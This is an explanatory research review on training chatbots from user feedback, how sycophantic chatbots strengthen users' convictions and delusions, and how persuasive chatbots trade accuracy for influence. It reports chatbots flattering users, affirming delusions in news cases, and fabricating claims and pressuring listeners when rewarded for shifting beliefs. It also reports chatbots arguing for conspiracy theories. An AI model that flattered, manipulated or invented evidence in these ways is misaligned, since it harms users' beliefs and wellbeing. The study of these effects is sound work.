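The team also used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Gemini resolved 70% of the issues without seeing the complaint and 89% after seeing it, while Qwen resolved 26% and 53%. These figures are less reliable than those for the planted errors. An AI judge decided whether each revision did what the user had asked, so a revision that followed a mistaken correction could count as a success. The judge's agreement with human checkers was 0.24, where 0 is chance, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

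An AI judge also had trouble recognising the benefit. The team took cases in which the revision made with feedback solved the problem and the one made without it did not, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which was better. For real complaints, it chose the correct revision in 34% of the cases from Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of those from Qwen. The judge was least reliable on errors that a similar model couldn't fix without feedback. A developer who uses an AI judge to filter user reports may therefore discard those that contain information the model lacks.

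Some of these problems go away when paid raters follow up users' reports, as they did for GPT-4. Users then only have to notice that something is wrong, and the raters can take time to check the answers. But the raters don't review errors that users don't notice.

### Whether training on users' replies improves accuracy

The experiments on revising answers involved no training. Studies that did train models on users' replies found mixed results, and few measured accuracy directly.

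Liu and colleagues collected conversations in which users were dissatisfied. They used GPT-4o-mini to write better answers, either from the original request alone or from the request and the complaint, and trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new answers. Including the complaint improved the score in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions. On the longer and harder questions of WildBench, it lowered the score in all four, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8. Rewarding praised answers and penalising criticised ones also gave mixed results. GPT-4 graded both tests for overall quality, so the scores may not reflect some factual corrections.

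Jin and colleagues found a clearer gain in accuracy, but with ideal feedback. They simulated users who pointed out the faulty step in each of 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematical problems, without correcting it. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters revised the solutions, then was trained on pairs in which the revision was preferred to the original. Its average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Real users often don't know where the mistakes are, whereas the simulated users' comments came from solutions that people had already checked.

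Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained directly on real conversations, without ratings or a reward model. For each word or word fragment in an answer, their method compares two probabilities:

signal = ln(probability given the user's next message ÷ original probability)

If a user asks for a yes or no and the model replies "YES, water is wet", the user may complain about the extra words. With the complaint in its context, the model gives "water is wet" a lower probability. This drop gives those words a negative training signal, which makes them less likely in later replies. If the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing.

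The team used about 14,000 WildChat conversations selected because they contained feedback. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Qwen3-8B improved from 62.5% to 63.3%. Two versions of OLMo 3 gained 0.3 points each, and the smaller Qwen3-4B did not improve. Qwen3-8B's gain disappeared when the team used randomly chosen conversations instead. Most of the models improved more on a test of general answer quality, in one case from 37.9 to 46.1, which suggests that they learned more from users' replies about what people want than about facts.

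The method also cannot check whether the user is right. If a user insists on a false claim and the model then accepts it, training could teach the model to make that claim from the start. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could deliberately steer a model this way.

### How OpenAI uses user reports now

OpenAI also uses error reports as test questions, which avoids rewarding a model for pleasing the person who complained. *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the May announcement of a new default model for ChatGPT, reports 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. In August, OpenAI reported that error rates on flagged conversations were roughly 60% lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant, and roughly 30% lower for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. An AI grader with web access, rather than users, checked the claims.

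A test built from old failures can exaggerate progress. If the older model made some of the flagged errors, a newer one could do better just by making its mistakes on other questions. But Sol's error rates also fell by roughly 60% on two sets of prompts that OpenAI had not selected from user complaints, so selection probably doesn't explain most of its improvement. The results don't show whether training on user feedback helped.

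OpenAI says less about how users' ratings enter training. In its August 2026 report, it states that the training data include information from users, but it does not mention thumbs-up ratings or their weight when describing the data. OpenAI was more specific about the router in GPT-5, released in August 2025, which decides which model answers a request. It trained the router on how often users switched models and which responses they preferred, as well as on measured correctness.

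## What agreeable chatbots do to users' beliefs

Users can enjoy flattery without believing it, so high ratings for an agreeable chatbot don't show that it changes their minds. Experiments since 2025 have tested whether it does by having people talk to chatbots that agree with them to different degrees. People whose chatbot takes their side end up surer of themselves than people whose chatbot opposes them. But using an ordinary chatbot has sometimes made people's decisions less one-sided than using none.

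### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on questions about people's own behaviour. They call it "social sycophancy" when a chatbot affirms the user's actions or self-image, not just a factual claim. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", it both contradicts and flatters them.

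The broadest test used 3,027 requests for personal advice. Each came with a human answer, usually a popular Reddit reply and occasionally a professional columnist's response. An AI judge labelled whether each answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

The paper's best-known finding is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a chatbot as "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user's view. This wording suggests a much smaller difference than the data show. People endorsed the user's actions in 39% of their answers, and 49% more than that would be 58%. But in the detailed results of Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, which has the same title as the paper, the models' average was about 87%. That is about 48 percentage points higher than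 the human rate, and more than twice as high.

Both rates cover only answers that clearly endorsed or criticised the action. Cheng and colleagues excluded answers that were neutral or only implied approval, because human checkers couldn't label them consistently. This removed between 57% and 86% of each model's answers and more than two thirds of the human ones. The preprint's figures imply that, across all answers, the models openly endorsed the user's actions 25% of the time and people 12%, while the models openly criticised them 3% of the time and people 19%. The gap therefore comes at least as much from the models criticising less as from their endorsing more.

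In another test, the models judged 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the community had found the poster at fault. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They had to choose between two verdicts, so random guessing would have produced about the same rate, and we can't tell from this figure alone whether the models were flattering posters or judging poorly. When the models could answer freely, the rate was 56%.

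The last test used 6,560 statements that mention harmful behaviour, such as lying about when documents were sent. When the models gave a clear answer, they endorsed the behaviour 47% of the time on average. In the preprint, the rates ranged from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates don't describe the newest chatbots.

### Conviction after a quarrel

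Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. The preprint reported two of them, with 1,604 people, and the version in *Science* added a third that varied whether participants thought the advice came from a person or an AI.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being a person whom Reddit users had judged to be wrong in a dispute. In one dispute, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Each participant read either a reply that said they were in the right or one that said they were in the wrong. In the third experiment, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. Afterwards they rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make things better, on a scale from 1 to 7.

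| | Imagined dispute, tone of reply varied | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Difference in feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Difference in willingness to repair | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Each difference is between people who got a sycophantic reply and people who got a critical one. The effects were smaller for people's own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who got critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got sycophantic advice.

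Neither a friendlier tone nor the stated source made a significant difference to either outcome. People trusted the advice less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much. Labelling advice as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to protect people from flattery. The effect was stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective.

The result may be partly due to the sycophantic chatbot rarely mentioning the other person's point of view, since a user who hears only about their own feelings has little reason to reconsider. In the live chats, the sycophantic version brought up that point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the critical version did.

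People also rated the quality of the flattering advice 9% to 15% higher. In the experiment on tone and the live chat, they trusted its source 6% to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions. If developers train on such ratings, they will reward the advice that made people less willing to apologise.

The experiment compared approval with condemnation, which limits what its results show about ordinary use. For the live chat, Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of the chatbot to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to regard them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They included no neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Participants also gave their ratings only after the conversation, so the gap could reflect approval raising their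 conviction, criticism lowering it, or both.

Greater conviction does not always mean a false belief, either. For the imagined disputes, the Reddit verdict provides a standard, although it reflects the norms of one online community. For the live chats, Cheng and colleagues sought ambiguous conflicts in which either side could have a reasonable case, and nobody judged who was at fault, so some of the participants who became more convinced they were right may have been right.

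The same caution applies to the finding that people prefer flattery. They preferred being told they were right to being told they were wrong, but that doesn't mean they want more agreement than an ordinary chatbot already offers.

Studies of a single conversation also can't show the effects of regular use. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,075 people, including one experiment that lasted three weeks. They report that sycophantic AI gives people immediate emotional support but over time makes dealing with other people feel like more work. Their results concern relationships, not the accuracy of beliefs, but someone who talks less to friends also hears fewer objections from them.

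### True examples that hide the rule

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, used a puzzle with a correct answer, which personal disputes rarely have. The puzzle is a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 task, in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them.

Many people guess that the numbers go up by two, but in this version the rule was only that all three are even. Someone who sees 8, 10, 12 next will feel confirmed, although these numbers fit both rules. An example such as 2, 8, 14 fits only the true rule, so it shows that the guess is wrong. A chatbot can therefore keep people from the truth by choosing examples that match their guess, even if every example is valid.

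Batista and Griffiths first worked out how such a chatbot would affect a user who reasons perfectly but assumes that the examples are a fair sample. If 60 of 100 users hold one view and 40 hold another, and the chatbot gives each user evidence that fits their own view, the split stays at about 60 to 40 on average, whichever view is true, but each user becomes more certain. The group learns nothing because the evidence depended on what the users already thought.

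In the experiment, 557 people each talked to a version of GPT-5.1 for three rounds. In each round they saw three numbers, stated their guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers assigned them at random to one of five versions:

| Version of the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers from a fixed list | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
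| Examples that contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Instructions to be agreeable, free choice of examples | 11.8% | not stated |
| Examples that fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the default chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random examples, and they became more confident while failing to find it. Of the people who saw random examples, 70% still didn't find the rule, so the examples mostly replaced false certainty with doubt. That is also an improvement, because people who are unsure of their answer can keep looking.

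The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. Batista and Griffiths predicted that people would find the rule less often with confirming examples than with contradicting ones, but the difference between 8.4% and 14.1% was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The default chatbot did significantly worse than contradicting examples on a one-sided test (p = 0.043), but the two-sided confidence interval just includes zero. The comparison with random examples is much clearer, but the researchers had not planned it as a main test.

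Batista and Griffiths had also predicted that confirming examples would have effects similar to, or stronger than, those of the default chatbot. The two did not differ significantly in discovery (p = 0.69) or confidence (p = 0.16). The researchers call them equivalent, but their test for discovery allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, twice the default chatbot's discovery rate. The data are consistent with the default chatbot behaving like one that only confirms, but they don't rule out a fairly large difference.

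In the group with random examples, 16% of people left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the group with confirming examples. That is too few to explain a gap of more than 60 points. The task is a bigger limitation, because people have no stake in a rule about even numbers and had nowhere else to look for evidence.

### Political opinions and everyday discussions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed four political topics with chatbots. After brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. Conversations with a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

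Rathje and colleagues also separated the effects of a sycophantic chatbot's one-sided facts from those of its praise. The facts accounted for users' more extreme and more certain views, while the praise accounted for their enjoyment. This fits the number puzzle, where the choice of examples mattered and telling the chatbot to be agreeable did not lower the rate of discovery below the default. If a developer removed the compliments but left the one-sided evidence, the chatbot would be less irritating but would distort beliefs just as much.

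People tended to regard the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as biased. A user who complains about bias may therefore be objecting to the chatbot that supplied the missing evidence.

As in the experiments on personal conflicts, chatbots explicitly instructed to agree or disagree had the clearest effects. Chatbots without such instructions had no effect on political attitudes, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which describes the study.

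*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found no significant difference in how much even strongly contrasting versions of a chatbot raised users' confidence (p = 0.30). Participants had short discussions, of about three and a half exchanges, with an objective chatbot, a default one, or one of two sycophantic ones. Across all four versions, their confidence in their opinion rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. Talking a subject through may make people more confident however agreeable the chatbot is. The study could also have missed a small difference, so its result doesn't contradict Rathje and colleagues outright.

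Participants rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic version 4.47. The default version's ratings were close to those of the sycophantic versions, so a developer who made it more objective could expect users to like it less.

Warmth may matter more for questions of fact than it did for disputes. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people searching for information agreed with a wrong answer more often when the chatbot was warm. They also agreed more if they trusted chatbots in general, and less if they were confident in their own knowledge. People who know little about a subject are therefore the most likely to accept a wrong answer, and also have the most reason to ask.

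### Decisions with and without a chatbot

Most of these comparisons leave out people who don't ask a chatbot. Someone who consults nobody may follow their first inclination, so Conlon and Schwardmann included a group with no chatbot in an experiment with 1,500 people.

Each participant made ten decisions from a set of thirty, which included how to invest money, how to update an estimate after new evidence, and how much to give to another person. They first said which way they were leaning, then made the decision either after talking to a chatbot or without one. Some of the chatbots were ordinary and others were instructed to be more sycophantic. The researchers measured how far apart people with opposite leanings ended up. Suppose that without a chatbot, people who lean towards generosity give $6 and the others give $2, a gap of $4. The gap would grow if chatbots pushed everyone further in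 the direction they were leaning, and shrink if chatbots made people reconsider.

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought the two sides 0.22 standard deviations closer together. At a lenient significance threshold, the gap shrank in 10 of the 30 tasks and grew in one. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann had asked for predictions, 82% expected the gap to grow.

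The more sycophantic version favoured supporting arguments by 59 points and weakened the effect, but it did not push people significantly further apart than having no chatbot (p = 0.34). The extra sycophancy was therefore harmful compared with the ordinary chatbot, though a slanted chatbot could still be better than none.

Conlon and Schwardmann think this happened because the conversations contained useful information and because people who expect flattery discount it. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. People's choices moved closer together when the chatbot stated more facts and more opposing arguments. The effect was larger among people who used AI at least weekly, who may have learned how much agreement to expect.

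Users rated the more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues, whose results seem to contradict this, compared approval with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot that already agreed a good deal with one that agreed even more. People may like roughly the amount of agreement that current chatbots provide. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models, the models were on average about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot, with no upward trend over time.

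Their results are the best evidence on whether ordinary chatbots distort decisions on average, because they cover many kinds of decision and include people who decided alone. But participants had only just formed their leanings, in tasks researchers gave them. Someone who has been angry at a sister for a week has more invested in being right. And when a decision depends on personal values, convergence isn't necessarily an improvement, since generous and thrifty people don't need to give the same amount.

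### How agreement could build up to certainty

An average over 1,500 people can hide severe effects on a few, especially if these effects develop over long conversations. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how such effects could develop. The users in the model are all simulated, and they update their beliefs according to the rules of probability.

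The user wants to know whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts undecided at 50%. In each round, the user voices an opinion chosen at random according to their current belief, so a user who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time. The chatbot then looks at two relevant facts and reports one. Each fact independently has a 60% chance of supporting the true view and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.

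A user who thinks the chatbot picks facts impartially will multiply the odds of a view by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for every fact in its favour and divide them by 1.5 for every fact against it:

odds = 1.5^(facts for − facts against)

Chandra and colleagues call it a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false view within 100 rounds. When the user has received eleven more facts for that view than against it, the odds are 86 to 1, or 98.9%. With a difference of twelve, the odds are 130 to 1, which is above 99%.

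An impartial chatbot picks one of the two facts at random, so it supports the false view in 40% of rounds and the true view in 60%. Over time the evidence favours the truth. The chance that a user will ever have seen 12 more facts for the false view than for the true one is (0.4/0.6)^12, or less than 1%.

A sycophantic chatbot that reports only true facts picks one that supports whatever the user has just said, when it can. If the user voices the false view, the chance that at least one of the round's two facts supports it is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. In the other 36% of rounds, both facts support the truth, so the chatbot has to report one of them. A user who keeps voicing the false view therefore gets, on average, 28 more facts for it than against it per 100 rounds, or 12 more after about 43 rounds.

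The process reinforces itself, because a user who leans towards the false view voices it more often and so receives more support for it. It can also strengthen belief in the true view, since a user who voices that view gets a supporting fact 84% of the time. Users who start out the same therefore come to believe different things, and for many of them, whether they move towards the true view or the false one depends on chance early on.

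Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 levels of sycophancy, from a chatbot that was always impartial to one that flattered in every round. They compared chatbots that could invent facts with chatbots that had to be truthful, and unsuspecting users with users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic:

| | Unsuspecting user | Forewarned user |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that can invent facts | Spirals increase with sycophancy, up to half of all users | Far fewer spirals, but still above the impartial rate when 10% to 50% of replies are sycophantic |
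| Chatbot that reports only true facts | Fewer spirals, but significantly above the impartial rate from 10% sycophancy | Fewer than for unsuspecting users, but significantly above the impartial rate from 20% sycophancy |

When the chatbot flattered users and invented facts in every round, half of unsuspecting users ended up believing the false view, because nothing it told them depended on the truth. Chatbots that invented facts at random also misled some users, but generally fewer, because their errors did not depend on the user's opinion.

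Users who had been warned about sycophancy had to work out from their chatbot's replies how sycophantic it was. If it agreed nearly every time, they noticed and stopped learning from it. A moderately sycophantic chatbot was more dangerous because it was informative often enough that they kept listening. A truthful chatbot misled these users even more than one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective truths leave fewer statistical signs of flattery. Reducing hallucination and warning users would therefore help but not remove the problem.

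This is consistent with the finding that people discount flattery on average. Most forewarned users in the simulation also discounted it, and the spirals happened to a minority.

The simulation shows that the mechanism is possible but doesn't measure how common it is. Its users can't consult a doctor, a friend or another website, and they spend 100 rounds on a single question, which is a lot. Chandra and colleagues chose the simulation's numbers arbitrarily, although they report that the pattern doesn't depend much on them. The unsuspecting user is also ideal only in a narrow sense, since they calculate perfectly but start from a false assumption about the chatbot.

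The 50% starting point matters most for outlandish beliefs. A user who initially gives a belief a 1 in 1,000 chance would need 29 more facts for it than against it to pass 99%. Such a user would also rarely voice the belief, so a sycophantic chatbot would mostly support the truth. The model better describes someone undecided about vaccines than someone who comes to think that reality is an illusion, unless something else has already made the idea seem plausible.

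### Reports of delusions

Chandra and colleagues developed their model in response to news reports about people who formed delusions during long chatbot conversations. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another man, Allan Brooks, became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

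The Human Line Project, which collects such cases, had documented almost 300 by late 2025. Press reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths, and AI companies faced five wrongful death lawsuits.

The reports establish that some people became severely deluded while a chatbot encouraged them. They also suggest that being aware of flattery offers limited protection. Transcripts show that both Torres and Brooks came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued anyway. Some forewarned users in the simulation did the same.

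These cases don't establish that the chatbots caused the delusions. People develop delusions without chatbots, and someone at the start of a psychotic episode may spend hours talking to one because of the illness. Other causes can also be present. Torres, for example, was taking ketamine, which can distort perception by itself. A transcript can show that a chatbot affirmed a delusion at every step, but not what would have happened if it had objected or if the person had never used it. Lawsuits contain allegations that a court has yet to test.

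The count of cases doesn't measure how common the problem is either. It may mix severe illness with milder episodes, and it includes only people who came forward or whose families did, so the true number could be much higher. But ChatGPT alone had about a billion weekly users by 2026, and many people in a group that large would develop delusions in any year, whatever software they used. To estimate the chatbots' contribution, researchers would need to compare how often delusions begin among otherwise similar people who use chatbots heavily, lightly or not at all. Health records could also help if they showed a rise in new cases soon after a sudden change in a widely used model, such as the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

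Experiments can't directly test whether a chatbot's agreement contributes to delusions, because it would be unethical to try to induce them in volunteers. The studies of quarrels, puzzles and political views make this more plausible, since they show that agreement can strengthen conviction. But developing a psychotic belief is a much larger change than moving one point on a seven-point scale, and it may have different causes.

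### Instructions and training

Almost all of these experiments changed a chatbot's instructions but not its training. They can show how agreement affects users, but not how much human feedback contributes to the effect. The default chatbots had received feedback training along with much other training, and none of the experiments included the same model without feedback training.

Other research shows that preference training can produce agreement (see "How a preference for agreement becomes sycophancy"). Combining the two sets of results is risky because agreement that comes from training may differ from agreement on instruction. Cheng and colleagues instructed their sycophantic chatbot to approve of whatever the user had done. A trained model may agree more selectively and argue better, which could make it more convincing. It may also correct plain errors and flatter only when the facts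 are unclear, which would make it less harmful than these experiments suggest.

Wen et al. and Liang et al. compared models with different training, but they used test questions and imaginary purchases rather than people's existing beliefs.

Meta's test of heart reactions had most of the design that is missing, but it did not measure what the users believed afterwards.

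## Persuasion and its cost in accuracy

A sycophantic chatbot strengthens a view the user already holds, whereas a persuasive one moves the user towards a view that someone else has chosen, such as the developer, an advertiser or whoever wrote the chatbot's instructions. Flattery therefore drives people with opposite views apart, while persuasion moves them all in the same direction. Users often give flattery a thumbs-up but may not enjoy changing their minds about an issue such as immigration, so a developer who wants a persuasive model has to measure the change in belief itself rather than rely on ratings for training.

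### How to measure persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on persuasive chatbots. The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and gave each of them one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view. Most then talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of that position. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement again.

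persuasive effect = average agreement after a persuasive conversation − average agreement in the control group

Conversations with the models moved people by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking to a model was more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

The team also checked the accuracy of what the models told people. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 factual claims from about 91,000 conversations, and a version of it with web search rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. The team counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

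### Training a model to change minds

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training for persuasion. One method trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. At each turn the chatbot drafted 12 replies (20 in the last experiment), and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. WebGPT used the same technique, called best-of-N selection, which doesn't change the chatbot's weights.

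The reward model learned from participants' opinions of a policy before and after the conversation, not from their judgements of the chatbot or its answers.

Imitation made no significant difference. Selection by the reward model added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two open Llama models. The effect of the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, which is probably the source of the paper's headline gain of "as much as 51%". This made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' draft replies were too similar for selection to help much.

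Instructions had a comparable effect. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6, which is 27% more. Two techniques from political campaigning did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive: moral reframing, which fits the argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's own views. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points.

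### More claims and more errors

The successful methods all produced many factual claims. Across the different instructions, each extra claim per conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

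| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points | −10 to −16 points in GPT-4o (March 2025) and GPT-4.5 |
| Reward model selects replies (Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 points, not significant | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

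Inaccuracies add up when someone combines the most persuasive methods. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at first. They contained an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in the average condition. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

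The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the team told the larger Llama model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. This was a weak test, since the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But in the rest of the data, inaccurate claims were also not linked to greater persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. A more likely explanation for the link between persuasion and inaccuracy is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

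### Belief change is a different reward from approval

A reward for changing beliefs is the same for a true argument as for a false one that works equally well. Choosing the best of 12 replies optimises only mildly for persuasion, because the model might have written any of them anyway, so the loss of accuracy was small. Reinforcement learning optimises more strongly. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes small Qwen models rewarded only for shifting the beliefs of a simulated listener. With a stubborn listener, the models fabricated about one claim per game before training and more than six after 100 training steps. They also began to pressure the listener with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief".

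These results don't measure the effects of ordinary RLHF, in which raters can mark an answer down for an error they notice. A reward based on participants' change of opinion includes no such penalty. Hackenburg and colleagues' models were also told to argue for one side. Most chatbots have no assigned position on rail fares or immigration, so training them to win more approval need not move users in any particular direction. Rewarding approval is most like rewarding persuasion when raters judge an argument for an answer they can't check, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, because raters then approve of whatever convinces them.

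The nearest thing to evidence about ordinary training is a comparison between two versions of GPT-4o. They were about the same size, but OpenAI trained them differently after text prediction, and the later version was more persuasive and less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues could not see what OpenAI had changed, so human feedback is only one possible cause.

A smaller experiment tested the training stages separately. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on persuasive text increased the change in participants' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. A further stage of preference training, using a method related to direct preference optimisation, added nothing (−0.01). Hackenburg and colleagues had found the opposite, that imitation had no effect and the reward model increased persuasion. The comparison of the last two stages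 involved only about 320 people, too few to rule out a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers had not preregistered the study. The effect of training for persuasion evidently depends on the data and the method. Neither team trained a model on ordinary approval ratings to see whether it became more persuasive.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Persuasion can also make beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it over three rounds, which took about eight minutes. The control group talked to the same model about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats.

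On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the control group. Belief had not rebounded significantly at follow-ups after ten days and two months. It fell even among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, though by less.

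The chatbot apparently persuaded people while staying almost entirely accurate. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of its claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. The chatbot did not significantly reduce belief among the few participants who named real conspiracies, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. It had instructions to argue against these theories too, so the model's knowledge seems to have limited how well it could argue for something false.

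In 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the study, which Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* summarises. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected dataset that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released that September has 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The reduction in belief is still about 20% and lasts two months, but the more detailed figures above come from the original version and may change slightly. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two experiments.

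### Talking people into them

The same method might also be used to promote conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief between 25 and 75, and a chatbot then argued either for or against it. Starting with undecided people made the two directions comparable. An automated check classified 91% of the theories as false.

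The study consisted of four experiments, the last of which used four different companies' models. Except in the row on accuracy, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence:

| Chatbot | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | Tried to argue for the theory | False claims when told to argue for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 97% | 26.5% |
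| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 97% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 85% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88% | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 94% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | not stated | 21% | 3.6% |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o moved people about as far towards the conspiracy theories as away from them. One participant's confidence that the government controls behaviour with chemicals sprayed from aircraft rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation with the standard version. The largest changes were more often away from the theories. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

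In the first two experiments, people rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger, more informative and less adversarial when it promoted the theory. If a developer had collected these ratings as user feedback, the feedback would have favored the chatbot that misled people. The paper's pooled result for all four experiments has the opposite sign, which conflicts with the paper's own summary, so this finding is secure only for the first two.

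### Instructions to be accurate

In the third experiment, the team withdrew GPT-4o's permission to invent evidence and added an instruction that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments". The increase in belief in the theories fell by about two thirds, while arguing against them worked about as well as before. The team made both changes at once, so the separate effect of the explicit rule is unknown. The experiment was exploratory, since the team hadn't preregistered it separately.

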